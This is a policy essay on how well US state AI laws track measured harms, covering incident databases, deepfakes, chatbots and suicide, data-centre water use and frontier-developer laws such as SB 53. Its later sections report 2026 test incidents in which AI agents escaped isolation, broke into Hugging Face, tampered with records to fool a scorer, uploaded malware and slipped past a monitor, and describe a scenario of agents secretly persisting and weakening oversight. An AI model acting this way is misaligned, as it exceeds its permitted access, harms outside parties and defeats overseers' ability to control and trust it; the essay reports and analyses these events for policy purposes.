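Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, whose contributors mostly send in news articles, held 1,460 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories, and it held 9,218. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database:

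1. Detection: the harm happens, and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer passes all six easily. The customer knows that a machine wrote it and posts a screenshot, and the company issues a statement. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where most people do not speak English. Applicants cannot see how the model scored people elsewhere, and none can afford to sue. The lender may replace the model before anybody notices the pattern.

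Moderate differences at each filter compound into a very large difference overall. If the filters work independently, an incident with an 89% chance of passing each one has about a 50% chance of passing all six, while an incident with a 46% chance at each has about a 1% chance.

Suppose that AI causes 1,000 equally serious harms in a year, and that these are the chances of a report.

| | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
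|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse harms | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Acute harms | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Acute harms make up 50 of the 59 reports (85%) but 10% of all harms. An analyst who knew the reporting rates could recover the true totals by dividing the 50 acute reports by 0.5 and the other 9 by 0.01. In practice nobody knows the rates, because harms that fail at the first filter can't be counted.

Legislators also have their own sources of advice. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and they analysed the 18 committee reports then available. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and discussed risks only briefly and in general terms. Alarmed legislatures would probably not have produced such reports. But a legislator who wants to know how large a harm is will learn little from them, and may rely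 on the news instead.

### Why incidents rise when a system gets safer

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three quantities. One can write the relationship as

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported.

If people use a system four times as much while engineers halve its rate of harm per use, the number of reported harms doubles. If journalists then become interested and report twice as large a share of the harms, that number doubles again, even though each use is half as dangerous as before.

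Self-driving cars are one of the few cases in which researchers know how much a technology is used. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate a collision rate per mile. News reports are a much poorer guide to risk. The AI Incident Database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in more than half of the months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. Abraham and colleagues tried several statistical corrections and concluded that no model of such data could determine the risk without expert interpretation.

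They also describe how eager the public is for a verdict. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post about fraud using deepfakes, which are AI-generated pictures, videos or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did. Four days later the *Guardian* reported on the post as a study, under a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale".

### What the states have enacted

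Congress has passed little AI legislation, so most American rules come from the states. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 99 the year before.

| What the 2025 laws do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 |
| Impose duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 |
| Impose no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 |
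| Impose duties only on government bodies | 22 |

Deepfakes account for 46% of these laws, which seems to support the critics, but the figures depend on what counts as an AI law. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 in 2025, while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a database that already listed 219 by August of that year. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked a different set of bills and found that most of those enacted concerned government use of AI or state investment. The pattern is similar among bills that never passed. In preliminary data from the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), AI in the public sector was the most common subject, with 223 bills, compared with 72 on child safety and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes.

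*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for a family-policy think tank, covers a longer period. Of 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, 82 dealt with deepfakes, 24 with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and insurance, and 10 with chatbots. Only 33 regulated the companies that develop or deploy AI.

Chatbots became a much more prominent subject of state AI legislation in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and enacted 14. California then passed several more laws on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a statement from an industry association that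 considers many state rules too broad.

Counting laws has much the same weakness as counting incidents, because a law that adds one sentence to a criminal code counts as much as one that makes a frontier developer hire outside auditors every year. The deepfake laws also deal with very different harms. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, while just over half have laws on deceptive AI-generated election material.

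Sexual deepfakes are vivid but hard to call minor. Mengesha and colleagues think they have become so common that population surveys would measure them better than incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Almendralejo in Spain, where school students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so no warning to its users could have protected them. A law against making or sharing such pictures targets the people who cause the harm.

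### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, at the start of a year of national elections around the world, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the following two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Biden still won the state's Democratic primary, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

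Researchers found little sign that deepfakes decided elections in 2024. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and judged that half had no deceptive purpose. They thought that in most of the other cases, someone could have produced a similar deception cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation measurably changed the American result, though it lacked the data to rule out an effect.

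These findings do not rule out that deepfakes changed some votes, because a fake recording that circulates in private messages may never reach a fact-checker. Curl and Rozenshtein also describe the "liar's dividend," a harm that a count of fakes would miss. Once people expect fakes, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as one. Publicity about deepfakes may make that harm worse.

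The new laws may also have prevented some trouble, as in the preparedness paradox. But only about 20 states had laws on election deepfakes when Americans voted in 2024, and the others had no obvious trouble either.

Later evidence suggests the laws may target the wrong source of harm. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Shortly before the 2024 election, the conversations moved Donald Trump's likely voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. The participants had agreed to take part, and the experiments measured stated preferences rather than votes. Still, the chatbots did not imitate real people, so a ban on deepfakes would not apply to them.

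Federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire, which most people would consider harmless. Election deepfakes therefore fit the critics' charge well. They drew great attention but caused little measured harm, and the laws against them were in places too strict and may have missed a stronger form of persuasion.

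### Chatbots and children

Much of the concern about chatbots comes from a few deaths. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the service Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the users' mental health problems.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often American users raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to their estimate of American users of all chatbots. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that the share of bad replies was about 60% until July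 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with bad replies | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds while the rate nearly halved, so a legislator who says the harm is growing and a company that says its product is getting safer can both be right.

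The estimates are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on especially difficult conversations, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may be better or worse. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen, and gave this a 59% probability. They gave a 10% probability that both had risen and 31% that the data couldn't settle the question.

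By contrast, the OECD monitor, which is based on news reports, held one matching American case for 2024 and three for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The figures do not conflict, because a bad reply is far less serious than a death, but they leave the number of deaths that chatbots cause almost unknown. Some people who talk to a chatbot about suicide would have harmed themselves anyway, and a chatbot may have persuaded others to seek help.

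The cases that made the news may also be unrepresentative because most involve teenagers. A 2025 survey found that 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week, and rules that protect only minors leave out these adults. Companion apps are also a small part of the market. Character.AI, the largest, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, while ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of the conversations in the estimate.

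California and New York passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and most of the 14 passed in early 2026 build on them. These laws require companies to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican bills more often add strict age checks and parental supervision. The rules on self-harm deal directly with the measured problem. The warnings seem less useful, since a lonely teenager may already know that the companion is a machine.

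Lawmakers could also choose the wrong test of safety. Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and found that harm occurred more often alongside misuse, weak oversight or an unsuitable setting than alongside defects in the model. In the Character.AI case, they argue, a long relationship could end in harm without any single message breaking a rule. An inspector who checked the chatbot's replies one at a time might miss the problem. Because the study counts only reported incidents, it doesn't measure how common each harm is.

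The new laws also don't explain the improvement in 2025. The rate of bad replies first fell when OpenAI released a new model that August, before either state's law was in force. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may have helped, but the timing alone cannot prove that they did.

Some states have gone further. Maine had required only that businesses tell customers when they were talking to AI, but in 2026 it banned therapy chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Such a ban may create another risk, because someone who cannot afford a therapist may turn instead to a general chatbot that nobody designed for therapy.

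### Data centres and water

Many of the data centres that run AI systems cool their computers by evaporating water. In 2024 the *Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, calculated that writing a 100-word email with one of OpenAI's models used 519 millilitres of water, about a bottle. The comparison was easy to picture and spread widely. A year later Google put the typical text request to its Gemini model at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops and about 2,000 times less. The figures are for different models and tasks, and the larger one includes water used by power stations, which Google left out.

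National totals are a better basis for law. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres, including those that do not run AI, directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is less than half of the roughly 39 billion gallons that the country's public water systems supply in a day. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity, a far larger share than they used of its water.

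Data centres that use a small share of a country's water can still be a serious burden on one town. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned the figure only after a long dispute over whether the city could keep it secret.

By Brennen's account, data-centre laws reflect the measured burden more closely than the vivid image of water use. Many of the 28 laws enacted by July 2026 protect other customers from higher electricity prices, tighten state oversight or withdraw tax breaks. Idaho limited which sources data centres may buy cooling water from, a sensible approach to a local problem because a gallon from a shrinking aquifer does more harm than a gallon of treated wastewater.

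Dozens of cities have gone further and temporarily stopped new data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. A pause gives officials time to study water and power supplies, but it may also send a developer to a drier place with weaker rules. Restrictions on water can also have a drawback, since cooling without evaporation generally takes more electricity. So far, though, attention to water has produced few laws that are clearly out of proportion to the harm.

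### Whether small laws crowd out larger ones

Even laws that are reasonable individually could together do harm if they drew attention away from larger dangers. A legislature has limited time, and voters who read that their state has regulated AI may stop asking for further regulation.

The cryptographer Wei Dai makes a related argument about research in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. They may allow deployment despite an illegible problem because they do not see it or do not grasp its importance. Dai therefore argues that solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

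Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems in 10 years and the illegible ones in 12, and companies will deploy a very powerful system as soon as they see no open problem. The system will then run for two years with dangers its makers have not recognised. If extra work solves the legible problems in 7 years, that period grows to five years. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem clear to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it. Another of Dai's essays, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of such problems, including the concentration of power that very advanced AI might bring and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

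The argument depends on leaders being willing to wait. If competition would make them deploy in year 5 regardless of unsolved problems, solving legible problems before then would make the system safer without making deployment happen sooner. Dai also considers an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that legible problems sometimes have to come first, because making today's models behave well may teach researchers what they need to know to control more capable ones. Dai replies that other problems may be even less legible, and safer to work on. One reader of the essay was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly. Dai answered that people could use the same reasoning to defend work on making AI more powerful.

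Applying this to state law requires a further step. A statute about chatbot warnings does not remove an obstacle to more powerful systems, because companies were not waiting for it. It could speed deployment only indirectly, by reassuring the public or by taking up the time of people who would otherwise have written stricter rules.

Supporters of the smaller laws can also reject the word "minor". A harm that is small in total can still be as severe as any other for the person who suffers it. Slovic's argument that a risk imposed on a child may be worse than one an adult knowingly accepts applies directly to sexual deepfakes and to chatbots that encourage self-harm. Calling these harms minor compared with a catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that.

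Narrow laws can also be defended as good design. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models have so many uses that a rule covering all of them must rely almost entirely on technical features, such as the computing power a model needed. Those features are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating particular uses and their effects, as many of the state laws do. This approach works best for harms that regulators can already connect with a particular use, and less well for a danger that may arise in any use.

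Small laws may also help officials gain the information and skills they need for larger ones. From July 2027, California's 2025 law will require companion-chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures would give officials better information than news reports do, though they would not show how many people were harmed. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the state's governor had also signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026. Officials who have learned to judge an audit of a chatbot may be better prepared to judge one of a frontier developer, though this is speculative.

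State laws give little support to the simple claim that regulating chatbots crowds out regulating frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois, the three states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as having laws on frontier developers, have all regulated chatbots too. California and New York led the country on both subjects in the same year. But these legislatures are active on most technology issues, so they might have done more about frontier developers if they had spent less time on chatbots. Most of the states that passed chatbot laws in early 2026 passed none on frontier developers, but only a handful of states had considered such laws.

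Laws against discrimination by automated systems are a more troubling case. Such discrimination is a diffuse harm that rarely enters an incident database. Brennen reports that broad legislation against it almost completely collapsed in 2026, just as chatbot laws multiplied. Colorado greatly reduced the scope of its 2024 law, which had been the most ambitious.

Vivid harms may have displaced diffuse ones here, but federal politics encouraged the same shift. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and to consider withholding broadband money from some states. The order named child safety and data centres among the subjects states should remain free to regulate. The order cannot fully explain the shift, because the Future of Privacy Forum had described a move from broad laws to narrow ones two months earlier. Companies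 had also lobbied against the Colorado law from the start.

Some campaigners hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, rather than crowd out attention to those risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen. It reports that, among messages about AI tested on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about human extinction had the least. It also reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in late August 2025.

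That is plausible, and it resembles what happened after some nineteenth-century mining and railway accidents. But the researchers wanted to find messages that work and did not follow people to see whether concern about children later became support for wider rules. Survey experiments have tested the reverse worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

A stronger test would compare states where a chatbot bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed, and track what each legislature did later about other AI harms. If small laws crowd out larger ones, the states that passed the bill should do less about those harms. Most chatbot laws date from 2026, so researchers will need several more years of votes to find out.

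## Whether AI law follows dramatic but unlikely scenarios

Other critics believe, by contrast, that talk of AI wiping out humanity has frightened lawmakers into regulating an event that will probably never happen, while discrimination, fraud and lost jobs get little attention. In their view, AI law repeats the mistake of the nuclear regulators who prepared for a huge pipe break and neglected small leaks.

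### The charge of panic

The investor Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of the charge in 2023, when he called fear of AI a moral panic and compared it with earlier alarms about electric light, cars and radio. An essay in the science magazine Undark also describes the risk as low, and it questions AI companies' motives because they give up much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already do.

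In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick objects that science-fiction scenarios mainly express fear and do not lead to realistic policies. Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, and he does not think AI is safe. In 2024 he wrote that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from AI that fails to do what people intended than from AI with malicious aims of its own.

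The comparison with earlier panics is weak because it lists technologies that people wrongly feared but omits dangerous ones they trusted, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, but their warnings could still be true. Self-interest also doesn't explain everyone who gives such warnings. In September 2026, for example, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned to warn against AI that improves itself.

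In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction had the least potential to mobilise people. This is evidence against the idea that films have made extinction a salient fear, because if they had, politicians should be able to win support by talking about it.

Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who studied political deepfakes, call AI "normal technology", but they do not use the term to dismiss concern about AI as panic. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, applies the term to electricity and the internet too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve.

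Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

Their main disagreement with people who want to slow AI down is about the remedy. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad range of defences rather than relying only on making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They want much more effort to go into resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

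Some researchers put the danger much higher than the critics do. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026 he gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. If he is right, extinction is dramatic but not especially unlikely, and lawmakers have given it too little attention.

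### What the frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its subject is catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

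- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost them up to $1 million. But California does not set a safety standard that models must meet, and no official has to approve a model before release.

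New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

These laws are modest, given that they came out of a panic about extinction. They address accidents on the scale of a plane crash that kills 50 people, and they mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and legislators then softened SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that reduced the duties of smaller developers and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

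California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, so the break-ins of 2026 cannot explain them. Legislators were acting on scenarios and expert warnings, which makes it especially important whether they chose the right scenarios.

### Failures that happen slowly

The critics have a stronger case against the words "single incident". Suppose unsupervised AI agents steal $50,000 from each of 40,000 small firms over two years. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but each theft is far below it. A lawyer could argue that the thefts form one incident because they share a cause, but a court might disagree. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would be linked to more than 50 deaths a year, but SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk.

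People could also lose control of AI slowly. Cotra (2026) describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* how agents might secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company. They could weaken the company's monitoring, draw newer models into the scheme, and gain more control as staff handed over more of their work. The scheme need not cause any deaths until very late. California's rules on internal use might expose it earlier, but only if the company looked for it and recognised what it found.

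The duty to report incidents depends even more on visible harm. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At an August hearing, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which researches law and AI, compared the three states' definitions and found it "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable. The break-in caused no known injuries, and the agents that tampered with records of their actions were trying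 to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

A law prompted by dramatic scenarios therefore did not clearly cover the most dramatic real event so far. LawAI argues that companies know far more than governments about AI's dangers, and that reports of real incidents can narrow this gap and settle disagreements. Near misses are especially useful because regulators can learn from them before anyone dies. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a near miss, and SB 53 would generally not require an AI company to report an equivalent one.

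OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter law would also bind its competitors, so the request may have been partly self-interested. Still, judging by what happened in July, the reporting rule was too lax.

### What "unlikely" leaves open

Suppose one AI product kills 1,000 people a year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion. The expected annual toll of the second product is

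1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000.

The two products are equally dangerous by this measure, although the second will very probably never kill anyone. A legislator who ignores the second product because a disaster is unlikely has considered the disaster's probability but not its severity.

The trouble is that the answer depends entirely on a probability nobody can measure.

| Annual chance of a billion deaths | Expected deaths a year |
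|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million |

Estimates of the risk from reactors can start from about ten core melts in 14,500 reactor-years. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no such base rate for one. That absence doesn't prove much about the risk. If the chance were 1% a year, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time. AI is also changing so fast that the early years may be a poor guide to later ones.

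Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past cases or tested theory to work from. This is a serious objection to Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year. For a population of more than eight billion, that means over 80 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 60 million a year now from all causes. An estimate that would justify almost any restriction needs stronger support than one researcher's judgement. But an estimate of one in a million is just as hard to defend, and a government that does nothing because the risk is uncertain is acting as if the risk were close to zero.

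Very small probabilities cause a further problem, because people can use them to justify almost anything. Suppose an official proposes a rule that costs $200 million a year, and the government values a saved life at $10 million. The rule breaks even if it saves an average of 20 lives a year. To do that, it only has to lower the annual chance of a billion deaths by

20 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 50 million.

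Nobody could detect such a small change, so nobody could prove the official wrong. An opponent might answer that the rule has the same tiny chance of delaying a cure for a deadly pandemic, and nobody could disprove that either. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

This objection does not apply to people who put the risk at 10%, because they are not relying on a tiny probability. They still have to show how much a particular rule would reduce that risk. A rule that barely reduces an enormous risk may be worth less than one that prevents half of a much smaller harm.

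Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle can guide decisions without probabilities, but only when people would give up little by being careful. A large company gives up little by publishing a safety framework. Stopping AI development for decades could mean giving up new medicines, so the principle gives much weaker support for such a halt.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which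 studies AI safety.

The agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They knew the attack was outside their task, and many recognised it was unethical. While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from taking private data. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

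OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Other companies have disclosed similar incidents.

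These tests differed from ordinary use. The developers had told the agents to attack software and had removed some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the instructions and software OpenAI uses with ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test.

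But AI companies routinely run such tests, often on models more capable than any they have released. Although the break-ins are therefore a poor sample of what happens to customers, they are a better sample of what can happen inside the companies, which is also where Cotra's scenario for losing control begins.

Anthropic's own figures show how much the measured frequency depends on what researchers count.

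| What Anthropic counted | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Break-ins among the test runs in its first review | 6 in 141,006, or 1 in 23,500 |
| Break-ins among all transcripts in a later, wider search | 7 in 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test modelled on the incidents | about 80% |
| The same, by two newer models | about 30% |

These figures are consistent because most of the 481 million transcripts were of tasks that gave Claude little reason or opportunity to break into anything, whereas the new test could not be solved within the rules. A journalist could accurately report the danger as one in 69 million or as 80%. It would be more useful for a legislator to know how often companies will put models in situations like the test, which none of the four figures measures.

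### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It concluded that, without proper safeguards, agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody told them to take. It also found that monitoring software it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen an early message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant.

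In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

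Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found no agents working together or trying to hide what they had done. But one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees these events, though neither report is especially flattering.

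Wijk and colleagues were more independent, but they had only six days at OpenAI and worked from a list of questions agreed with the company. Legislators would particularly want to know whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the investigators examined neither question. They also relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, and they caught it making errors.

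Cotra went further in her own essay, in which she was not speaking for METR. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She was describing how much worse the agents' behaviour had become, not giving a takeover a 50% chance of happening.

### How far the break-ins should move an estimate

AI agents have attacked outside systems without being told to, so anyone who thought they never would was wrong. These break-ins should change a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe less if that person already expected them.

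Suppose two people agree that, if AI is heading for a catastrophe, there was a 90% chance of a break-in like July's by the end of 2026. One thought the chance was 60% if AI was not heading for a catastrophe, and the other thought it was 5%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same one used earlier for a quiet New Year.

| Chance of a break-in if no catastrophe is coming | Strength of the evidence | An estimate of 1% becomes | An estimate of 10% becomes |
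|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 | 15% | 67% |

According to the *Undark* essay, there was no obvious path from the models of its day to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Others had expected break-ins. Before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also shows that researchers were already assessing whether agents inside four AI companies might go rogue. People who expected break-ins should raise their estimates only a little, since they had mostly allowed for them already, while readers who relied on the essay's judgement have more to reconsider. As with reactor accidents, only forecasts that people wrote down beforehand can show who expected the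 trouble.

The break-ins are also stronger evidence for some steps towards a catastrophe than for others. OpenAI's agents worked together on a large scale, ignored limits they understood and tampered with records. But they were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day it noticed suspicious activity. Nobody has shown that such agents would pursue aims of their own for months while hiding from the people in charge. The incidents are good grounds for stronger isolation, monitoring and reporting, but they give much weaker support to any particular estimate of the probability of extinction.

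### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, anyone who estimated the danger from public reports missed about two-thirds of the cases.

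OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's admission that it missed early signs helps the state's case, but the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

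Bonta did not rely on SB 53. He sued under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which legislators wrote long before frontier AI existed. The fine is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count the violations differently, but the state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them matter much more.

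States have used general laws against everyday harms too. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the marketing of ChatGPT to the public, including children. The state attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of concealing serious risks. The two lawsuits show that officials can pursue both kinds of harm without waiting for a new AI law, but they are too few to show how states divide their effort, and Florida filed before the July attack.

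### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

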